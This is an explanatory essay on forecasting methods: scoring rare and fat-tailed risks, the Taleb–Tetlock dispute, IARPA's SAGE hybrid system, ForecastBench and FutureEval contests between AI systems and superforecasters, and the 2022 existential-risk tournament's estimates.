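If 2,000 questions come in groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, they are equivalent to about 417 independent questions. Repeated forecasts on the same question are even more strongly correlated, so Friedman and colleagues treated their 888,328 forecasts as 380 independent observations.

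Rare events are especially likely to come in clusters. A severe pandemic could resolve questions about deaths, border closures, school closures and economic output within a few weeks. A forecaster who had worried about pandemics would score better on all of them, but those scores would be evidence of little more than one correct judgment.

### A single forecast of extinction

Extinction questions pose a more basic scoring problem, because nobody would be left to record a "yes". Forecasts could be scored only after a "no", where the Brier penalty for a forecast probability p is p² and the log penalty is −ln(1 − p). Both are lowest at p = 0, so scoring rules that normally reward honesty would instead reward forecasters for saying that extinction is impossible, whatever they believe.

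Survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence about who was right. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.01%. Both expect survival, so it would favour the second person by a ratio of only 0.9999 to 0.9, or 1.11. Someone who had found the two equally credible would then give the second a 53% chance of being right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that tournaments are poorly suited to this task because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

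### Taleb's objection

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, argues more generally that skill on yes-or-no questions is of little use where losses are fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous cases account for much of the total harm. A yes-or-no forecast gives the chance of passing a threshold but not how far past it the outcome might go.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, puts this mathematically. Let X be the size of a loss and K a high threshold. For many fat-tailed quantities,

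P(X > K) = (L ÷ K)^α

where L sets the scale and α, the tail index, determines how quickly large losses become rarer. A lower α means a fatter tail. If α is above 1, the average size of the losses that exceed K is

K × α ÷ (α − 1)

If losses follow a bell curve, those that pass a very high threshold exceed it only slightly. If they follow a power law with α = 1.16, the value at which 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, those that pass the threshold average about seven times its size. Two kinds of disaster could therefore each have a 1% chance of killing more than a million people, but when they do, one typically kills just over a million and the other kills an average of about seven million. A forecaster who said 1% for both would get the same expected Brier score on each.

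Probability and expected harm can move in opposite directions. If a 2% chance of a million deaths becomes a 1% chance of 100 million, the probability of disaster halves while expected deaths rise from 20,000 to a million.

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) found from 2,500 years of data that pandemic deaths are extremely fat-tailed. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020), a response to early COVID-19 forecasts, put the tail index for pandemics below 1, where a power-law distribution has no finite average. Taleb and his colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade". An average of Brier scores stabilizes fairly quickly because each score lies between 0 and 1, but an average of fat-tailed losses does not. By their calculation, when the tail index is about 1.13, an average needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable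 as an average of 30 from a bell curve.

### The reply, and who is right

*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) answers that superforecasting was never meant to estimate the size of extreme losses. IARPA wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon.

They describe the two programs as complementary. Any warning system must trade missed threats against false alarms, but better forecasters can catch the same share of threats with fewer false alarms. In their illustration, based on rough estimates of skill in ACE, superforecasters who catch 84% of real threats also raise false alarms in half of the harmless cases, while ordinary forecasters who catch the same share raise them in 67%. Policymakers, who bear the consequences, would still decide how many false alarms to accept.

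Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also argue that precaution depends on judgments of probability. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo want evidence of safety before society takes a risk that could spread and multiply, but they concede that some risk claims are "frivolous". Rejecting those claims requires judging them too improbable to act on. Without such judgments, anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology.

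They concede that the benefits of their methods may fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how rare events must be before that happens. For extreme risks, they suggest asking for forecasts across a full range of outcomes and using the log score. They also mention extremal dependence indices, which statisticians designed to measure the accuracy of warnings about rare events.

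In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) reject the idea that the programs are complementary. They point out that a small error in a probability can correspond to a huge error in the size of an event. If the tail exponent α is 0.5, for example, halving the probability of exceeding a threshold quadruples the threshold. They also ask whether moving a forecast of conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. This is a fair challenge to the value of small gains in accuracy, but a weaker challenge to the value of larger ones. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had asked what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if the chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%.

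Taleb is right that a good Brier score does not show skill at estimating expected harm. But he goes too far in rejecting yes-or-no forecasts, because forecasters can use his own mathematics to combine them into such an estimate. The 2023 paper shows that the expected loss from outcomes above K equals K × P(X > K) plus the sum, over all higher thresholds, of the chance of exceeding each one. Since deaths cannot exceed the world's population, a few yes-or-no questions at increasing thresholds can approximate this sum.

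Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of killing more than a million people, and that chance falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in the death toll (α = 1). The table shows how much each tenfold step adds to expected deaths, and how many questions we would need to distinguish the probability at that step from one ten times lower using the log score.

| Deaths exceed | Probability | Added to expected deaths, up to the next step | Questions needed |
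|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 23,000 | 1,070 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 23,000 | 10,800 |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 23,000 | 108,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.001% | 21,000, up to 8 billion | 1.1 million |

Adding the initial K × P(X > K), which is 10,000, brings expected deaths to about 100,000. Each step adds about the same amount to this total, but only the first is close to testable. If α is below 1, as Taleb and his co-authors estimate for pandemics, the least testable steps add the most. Yes-or-no forecasts can therefore describe a fat-tailed risk, but a tournament record provides almost no evidence about the most important part of that description.

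Taleb's preferred alternative, extreme value theory, estimates the shape of the tail from the largest past events. This is a better starting point for pandemics and wars, which have long histories. But it has no data to use when a type of catastrophe has never occurred, and Tetlock and his co-authors are right that some judgment of probability is then unavoidable.

The objection about size also applies less to human extinction itself, which is a yes-or-no event with a fixed number of deaths for a given population. The sample-size problem is most extreme for forecasts of extinction.

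### Asking for very small probabilities

Forecasts of rare events depend heavily on how researchers ask for them when there are no scores to correct the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found this in a survey of the public that accompanied its 2022 tournament. One version asked for odds and gave examples, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. The median answers were 1 in 15 million for human extinction before 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, far below the answers people gave as percentages.

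We can't assume that either version shows what people really believed. People who answer in percentages may treat 1% as the smallest reasonable answer, and people who have just read about lightning may choose a number close to the odds of being struck. The new version changed both the format and the examples, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Experts with settled views and superforecasters used to thinking in probabilities may be less easily swayed, but that needs testing.

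In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the institute, Morris (2023) describes a "Heisenberg effect" in which people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once asked about them. The institute proposed three tests.

- **Consistency.** Researchers can check whether a person's answers fit together. A constant 0.1% risk each year implies about 7.7% over 80 years, so someone who gives 0.1% for both has made a mistake. But consistent answers can all be wrong by the same factor.
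- **Simulated worlds.** In an artificial world, researchers know the true chance of a rare event and can run it as often as they like. This would show whether people can reason about small probabilities when they can learn how the world works. It would not show whether they understand the causes of a real catastrophe.
- **Comparison with known risks.** People may find it easier to say whether an event is more or less likely than a lightning strike than to produce a number. The public survey suggests that the choice of comparison could itself shift the answers.

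Researchers have tried the last idea in other fields. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* reports three studies of whether risk ladders, which list familiar hazards in order of likelihood, make people's estimates more consistent, valid and accurate. People also give fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100% when they mark a visual scale from 0% to 100% than when they write a number in a blank space.

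In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as forthcoming. Until tests show which format works best, researchers can at least put the same question to randomly chosen groups in different formats and publish all the answers. If the medians differ a thousandfold, that gap is a better measure of the uncertainty than the spread of answers within any one format.

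The question also has to make clear how extreme the event is. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris's post, noted that the tournament defined extinction as the world's population falling below about 5,000, which would mean 99.99994% of people dying. He suspected that many forecasters were instead estimating the chance of losing 99% to 99.99% of people, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors. Asking about several levels of loss would show whether forecasters distinguish between them.

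## Combining people with machines, and the rise of AI forecasters

ACE's methods all relied on enough people being willing to answer questions. IARPA's later program, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC), tested whether machine models could make a crowd more accurate or let it cover more questions. HFC's models mostly extrapolated time series. By 2026, language models that read the news and reason about it were competing with the best human forecasters, which makes it less clear what people still add.

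### The SAGE system

IARPA funded two main teams, one at Raytheon BBN and one at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. The California team built SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), a website where people could see a model's forecast before making their own. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* describes the system and its main trial.

About 45% of the questions were about a single series of numbers, such as an interest rate or an oil price. For these, SAGE's software read the question, found the data and fitted a model that gave a probability for each possible answer. The standard model was ARIMA, which predicts the next value in a series from its recent values and the model's recent errors. The team also built special models for elections and leaders' resignations, and tools that reused the answers to similar past questions, but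 these covered few questions or were inaccurate.

IARPA did not let the teams choose or tune models by hand for each question, and new data sources sometimes arrived only a couple of hours before people began forecasting. Under these conditions, simple models did best. The California team's best candidate, out of 28, was an average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent values more weight. It clearly beat a neural network.

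The trial ran from April to November 2019 and had 1,085 participants and 398 questions. A contractor recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and the SAGE participants earned $20 for each weekly set of at least five forecasts. The team randomly assigned its 547 people to one of three versions of the site:

- **Data.** People saw news articles and a chart of past values.
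- **Models.** People also saw the ARIMA forecast.
- **Interactive.** People could also switch models, change the range of data or adjust the forecast themselves.

Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions. IARPA's testers ran a separate control group of 538 people, who used a different website with no charts or models.

Some SAGE participants also had half an hour of cartoon training on probability, how the models worked and how far to trust them. The others read popular articles about forecasting. The trained group was more accurate by about half a standard deviation.

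### How SAGE weighted people and models

SAGE first combined the human forecasts. It kept the newest 40% of forecasts on each question and gave more weight to people who had good records, updated often in small steps, or wrote long explanations with sources and figures. It then added the model's forecast, counting it as eight people of average skill on questions with a data series and as four on other questions, where the models were cruder.

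If all the people have equal weight, the rule is

combined forecast = (n × h + k × m) ÷ (n + k)

where n people have an average forecast of h, and the model's forecast m counts as k people. Suppose the people average 60%, the model gives 30% and k is 8. With 40 people the combined forecast is 55%, but with only four it is 40%. The team had first tried giving the model a fixed share, such as a quarter of the crowd's weight. Counting it as a number of people works better when a question attracts little interest, because the model then has more influence.

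The best version of the system also made little use of extremizing. It moved combined forecasts towards 50% at the start of the season, when the team knew little about its forecasters, and pushed them only slightly away from 50% by the end.

### What the trial found

The best official SAGE method had an average Brier score of 0.3065 on the 0 to 2 scale, a 9.8% improvement on the 0.3398 scored by the best method that used only the control group. IARPA reports a 10% increase in accuracy over its baseline for the program as a whole, probably based on this comparison or a very similar one.

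Crediting the machines with the whole 10% gain would be a mistake, because SAGE's winning method combined forecasts from its own participants and from the control group, and so used about twice as many people as the method it beat. The team reran the season with parts of the system removed to see where the gain of 0.033 came from.

| Forecasts combined with SAGE's formula | Gain over the best control method | Share of the total |
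|---|---|---|
| Control group only | 0.010 | 31% |
| Control group and SAGE participants | 0.032 | 97% |
| Both groups and the machine models | 0.033 | 100% |

Adding the models at the last step contributed only 3% of the gain. The models also had an indirect effect, because many SAGE participants had seen model forecasts before making their own. This comparison cannot separate that effect from the benefit of adding 547 people.

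The questions covered by the team's strongest model give a better estimate of how much the models helped. On these, crowds that could see model forecasts had Brier scores 6% better than crowds that could not. Adding a model when combining the forecasts improved the score by another 2 to 3%. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own, so the trial is modest evidence that the models improved accuracy.

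### Where the models helped and where they hurt

Seeing a model had both benefits and drawbacks for individual forecasters. The team adjusted the scores for each question's difficulty, so that zero is average and lower is better.

| Version | Average | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no charts or models | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Data | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Models | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
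| Interactive | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The control group had the best average and median scores. The model forecasts seem to have helped only skilled people, whose scores appear in the last column. On questions with charts, skilled forecasters who saw models scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for skilled forecasters in the control group. Good forecasters may be better at recognising when a model has missed something, although the control group used a different website, which makes the comparison less certain.

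The interactive version tested a remedy for algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust advice less when it comes from a machine. Earlier research had found that people accept a model more readily if they can adjust it. In the trial, people rarely used the controls, and they did not do well on the questions with charts.

The team also compared models with people on 153 questions. The two best-known models beat the simple average of the human forecasts but did slightly worse than the best weighted combination of those forecasts. Models' and people's scores had a correlation of only 0.3, so they often did badly on different questions. This is a good reason to combine them, since one can often make up for the other's mistakes.

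Many of the models' worst forecasts came from bad data. For example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development sometimes revised its past figures, and technical faults corrupted counts of armed clashes. The team concluded that it should have covered fewer questions and checked the data more carefully. It also looked for features of a question that would predict whether a model or the crowd would do better, but found no clear pattern.

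The models were most useful when there were few forecasters. The team randomly deleted participants to simulate spreading the same crowd over many more questions, and accuracy fell less when the combined forecast included a model. Another simulation dropped the worst forecasters as results came in and limited the number of forecasts on popular questions. This used 38% of the forecasts and improved the average score from 0.397 to 0.375. An agency with a fixed budget could therefore have answered more questions without losing accuracy, which was probably more valuable than the 10%.

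### ForecastBench and its adjusted scores

HFC's models needed a suitable series of numbers to make a forecast, whereas a language model can attempt any question written in words. One with a search tool can also look up recent news. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that compares these systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions.

- **Dataset questions.** Software generates these from templates and public data, such as share prices, economic statistics, records of armed conflict and Wikipedia pages.
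- **Market questions.** These come from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. They include one-off events that have no data series.

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and the newest AI systems have answered none of the same ones. Raw Brier scores would therefore mix skill with the difficulty of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) explains the solution, a difficulty-adjusted score:

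adjusted score = (p − o)² − d

where d is an estimate of the question's difficulty. For a market question, d is the market's own Brier score. If the market price is 80%, a forecaster says 90% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A negative score means that the forecaster beat the market.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a two-way fixed effects model. It treats each Brier score as the sum of the forecaster's general skill, the question's difficulty and chance, and estimates the first two from everyone's results. The institute can then compare forecasters who answered different sets of questions, provided that enough other forecasters answered more than one set. The comparison becomes less reliable as the chain of overlapping forecasters between 2024 and the present grows longer.

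Since March 2026 the institute has published results as a Brier Index. To calculate it, the institute adds the average difficulty of all questions to a forecaster's average adjusted score, takes the square root, subtracts that from 1 and multiplies by 100. Always answering 50% on questions of average difficulty gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the institute withdrew its claim that the index was strictly proper. If calculated on a single question, the index would depend on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. Taking the square root only after averaging many questions nearly removes this problem.

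### The finding of parity in July 2026

In January 2026, superforecasters were still more accurate than language models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the lead at 0.017 on the 0 to 1 Brier scale, or about a year of progress by language models. Extending the trend gave November 2026 as the date when the models would match superforecasters, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

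Parity came somewhat sooner. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had overall accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

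The leading systems work in different ways. According to Bastani and colleagues, xAI gave its model a question and some search tools, collected eight forecasts and averaged them. Cassi's system broke each question into smaller ones, searched for recent information, collected forecasts from several models and had another model review their reasoning.

"Indistinguishable" is a weaker finding than "equal". If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, the figure was between 14% and 16%. But such results are also likely when there is a real gap and too few questions to detect it. The institute describes the evidence as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

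Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes superforecasters surveyed by the institute who were also concerned that an AI system could eventually pass the human score by luck, because new systems enter every two weeks. By July, luck was a less likely explanation because several systems from different companies were close to the human score, though many use the same underlying models and so are not fully independent attempts.

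The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the old comparison. No results had appeared by early December.

### Were the human forecasts a fair comparison?

The sharpest criticism came from Good Judgment Inc, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast*, published a week after the July announcement, objects that the human scores come from people who worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts. In an earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company estimated that about eight superforecasters answered each question. Its paid projects typically use at least 16, who discuss the question and revise their answers.

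*The Copier Line* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus, reports that the superforecasters' raw Brier score was 0.083 on the 57 market questions that had resolved by August, and that Cassi's adjusted score was better by about 0.005. Teamwork improved ordinary ACE volunteers' scores by about 10%. A similar gain would lower the superforecasters' score by roughly 0.008, enough to put them back ahead of Cassi. They might gain less, since their individual forecasts contain less noise for a team to remove. The July result is therefore weak evidence about how well superforecasters do as a team, though it is good evidence about how well they do alone.

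### The dispute over copied market prices

On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on the site that supplied the question, so an AI system could simply repeat it. The institute itself found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. According to the passage Good Judgment quotes, 26 of the model's 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. Good Judgment argues that such scores are no evidence of a model's own ability, and that nobody had checked whether the top systems were doing the same.

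Dominus tested this objection by calculating the score a forecaster would get for submitting the price unchanged. The table gives Brier Index scores (higher is better) on market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster or rule | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, no price shown (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, price shown (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
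| Copying the newer price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Copying the market price cannot alone explain Cassi's result, since a forecaster that only copied it would have scored about four to six points less. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and at least one cited the price as a reason for a forecast. Both Cassi and the superforecasters probably added something to the price, but the evidence is weak. Cassi beat the market by 0.022 on the Brier scale (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (interval 0.002 to 0.035).

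Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they had been shown. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters can be judged without this correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis began.

Even so, Good Judgment has identified a limit. The test models in the first two rows could not use search or other tools, and without the market price they did little better than someone who always answers 50%. Cassi's system also uses the price directly. In the version that Bastani and colleagues describe, a model reviews any forecast that differs greatly from the market's, and this step improved the score by nearly 0.01. The market half of ForecastBench therefore measures how well a forecaster can improve on a crowd's estimate, so it is a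 weaker guide to performance on questions that no crowd has considered.

Another weakness of the Brier Index is that scores from different months should not be compared, because everyone's score falls when the average difficulty of the question pool rises. The superforecasters' forecasts could not have changed between April and August, but their score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the pool had become harder on average.

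### Data-rich questions with early answers

Good Judgment's other main objection is that dataset questions suit machines, which can quickly find base rates in long series of figures. It adds that some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but most of those resolved so far are short-term.

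Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test of forecasts about US interest rates. The AI system only equalled the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Before the Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064 on the 0 to 1 scale. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which is a useful record but covers only one narrow subject.

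The company also praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date, and noted that its professional forecasters had beaten AI "by a large margin". Newer results from that contest have weakened the argument.

### FutureEval, where people and bots answer the same questions

Metaculus's FutureEval sets teams of AI forecasters, or bots, against ten professionals it chose for their records on its site. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring season, when both sides answered 99 of the same questions. These covered politics, economics, science, sport and technology, and included yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numeric questions.

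The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots for the team by their results on other questions, so the comparison itself did not reward lucky ones. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(b ÷ p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals gave to what happened. A negative score favours the professionals.

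| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the correct answer a 60% probability, the bots typically gave it about 49%. At −0.26, the bots would give it 59.8%. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was far from significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could be roughly six points in either direction. The evidence that the bots have improved greatly since 2025 is strong, but it cannot show whether they or the professionals are now better.

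Individual professionals still did well. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, and they took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, cautions that such results are closer to exhibition matches than to a strict test. (Robert de Neufville is a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies.)

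Several of Good Judgment's objections don't apply to FutureEval. The bots and professionals forecast at the same time, the professionals could talk to each other, and many questions had no convenient data series. Bots could still search for related market prices, but so could people. The objection about horizons still applies, because the questions in these seasons resolved within months.

### Conditional questions

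AI forecasters seem weaker on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Policymakers often need such forecasts, for example to compare the chance of an accident with and without a new law. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander (2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*) that the institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because the systems did not fully understand what conditional questions asked. The staff expected gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters. The institute was preparing a new test.

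A correct conditional forecast can also be a poor guide to policy. In Alexander's example, someone wants to know whether electing the opposition would harm the economy. Suppose the economy has a 40% chance of being weak on election day. The opposition wins 70% of the time if it is weak and 40% if it is strong. A recession follows 50% of the time after a weak economy and 10% after a strong one, whoever wins. The chance of a recession if the opposition wins is then

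(0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 32%

The same calculation gives 20% if the opposition loses. Both forecasts are right, but the election has no effect on the economy in this example. The opposition is more likely to win when a recession is already on the way.

One remedy is to forecast each case separately. With a weak economy, the chance of recession is 50% whoever wins, so the apparent effect disappears. Ten such background factors, each with two possible values, produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. Nobody has shown how well this works. The institute's staff plan to study it in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. Success there would show that an AI system can distinguish cause from coincidence under known rules, but doing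 so in the real world would be harder.

### Which of HFC's lessons survive

Weighting forecasters by skill has held up best. In the summer season, Wilson found that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The spring results were similar. Teams of two to ten bots did better than the top bot alone, and much larger teams did worse. Averaging still removes noise, but adding weak forecasters eventually makes the combined forecast worse.

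Recalibration is still worth testing, although HFC's settings don't show how much to apply. SAGE's best method changed its correction during the season as evidence accumulated. Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that it doesn't recalibrate because current language models are already well calibrated. The bot makers Wilson surveyed after the spring season disagreed about whether recalibration helps.

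**The case for supplementing models with people where data are thin** is now weaker. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* argues that people can use indirect and unstructured information, and SAGE's models were of little use on more than half of the questions. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a research review, still concludes that human judgment is critical where data are sparse. But language models can now use unstructured information too. De Neufville used to think that hard-to-measure judgment gave people a lasting advantage, but now thinks that people often rely on it because they lack time for a full analysis. He writes that an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. One such system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

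The spring results slightly support the older view. Bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions but lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple choice. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, and Wilson warns against giving these differences much weight.

### Do people still improve on the best machine forecasts?

A contest between people and machines doesn't directly answer this question, because a person can be worse than a machine and still improve the combined forecast. When the two are about equally accurate, as in FutureEval, a simple average of their forecasts should help. Suppose the professionals give the correct answer 80% on one question and 50% on another, while the bots give it 50% on the first and 80% on the second. Each side has an average Brier score of 0.145 on the 0 to 1 scale. Averaging their forecasts gives 65% on both questions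 and improves the score to 0.1225.

Under both the Brier score and the log score, the average of two forecasts always scores at least as well as the average of their separate scores, and it scores better whenever the forecasts differ. Since the professionals and the bots almost tied in summer 2026, averaging the two teams' forecasts would have matched or beaten the bots alone on those questions. The size of the gain depends on how much the teams disagreed. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which suggests the two teams made different mistakes.

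If machines pull ahead, people will need to make increasingly different mistakes to remain useful. Let the typical error be σₘ for the machine and σₕ for the person, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. If neither is biased, the person deserves some weight only when

ρ < σₘ ÷ σₕ

Suppose the machine is typically off by 10 percentage points and the person by 12. Including the person's forecast can improve the combined forecast if the correlation between their errors is below 0.83. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the person is about a third, which reduces the combined error to 9.3 points. At 0.9, including the person doesn't help. Forecasters who consult an AI system first will probably make mistakes more similar to its own, so it would be better for them to record their own forecasts beforehand.

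Averaging human and machine forecasts is also safer than letting anyone overrule the machine. In HFC, only the more skilled participants seemed to benefit from seeing a model's forecast. Good Judgment says it always involves people in its client work and has not found language models equal to superforecasters there, although it describes its sample as small. A better test would randomly assign questions to the best AI system alone, to that system averaged with independent human forecasts, or to skilled people who could edit the system's answer. Any improvement from adding people would have to justify the expense and delay, since Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

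People and machines can also share an error, which averaging their forecasts would not remove. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible on a site where most yes-or-no questions resolve "no". But people and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress, and on questions about it this advice could reinforce that error.

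## The 2022 existential risk tournament, scored against outcomes

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is an early record of how far forecasters underestimated AI progress. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast outcomes ranging from AI test scores a few years ahead to human extinction by 2100. Enough time has passed to score some of the short-term forecasts and check whether the people who did well on them were more or less worried about the long term.

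### Who took part

Ezra Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, began planning the tournament with Philip Tetlock in 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published estimates of the main risks to humanity in *The Precipice*, and many people were citing them. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says he and Tetlock wanted to know whether a large group of specialists and proven forecasters would give similar numbers.

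The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. A post that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute and the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* both swap these numbers. The swapped count of 80 superforecasters cannot be right, because Hadshar's own table shows that 88 answered the questions on AI risk.

The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, climate change or biological threats. About 500 people applied, and the researchers used publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert. The experts were not a representative sample of any field. According to a reader's comment quoting the full report, posted on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared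 with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he dealt with, according to his account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's July 2023 post *The Extinction Tournament*.

Selection may also have had the opposite effect. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. He adds the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend four months forecasting them.

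### Four stages and three kinds of reward

Earlier in 2022, Karger and colleagues called for tournaments that hold people accountable for short-term accuracy while testing new ways to advance long-term debates. The XPT tried to do both in four stages.

1. Each person made forecasts and explained them without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. They could then revise their forecasts.
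3. The organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

Everyone answered the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-term questions. McCluskey counted 59 questions. The institute's figure is 172, probably because it counted each date within a question separately.

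The institute set money aside to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. It also gave cash prizes for the explanations that teammates voted most useful. Neither reward could make people forecast carefully for 2100, so for distant dates the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say and scored better the closer they came.

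Karger and his co-authors had some evidence that rewarding people for predicting superforecasters' answers improves accuracy. They divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and gave them short-term questions. One group had no incentive, one earned money for matching the outcomes, and one earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the first. But this shows only that predicting superforecasters' answers is a good substitute for predicting outcomes on questions that superforecasters answer well. Also, the risk estimates that the institute mainly reports are people's own beliefs, which earned them nothing directly.

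### The estimates of risk

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for AI. The expert medians include only AI specialists, 30 of whom answered the catastrophe question and 29 the extinction question.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
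|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimates of AI risk by 2100 were about six times as high as the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction. For risks from all sources together, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

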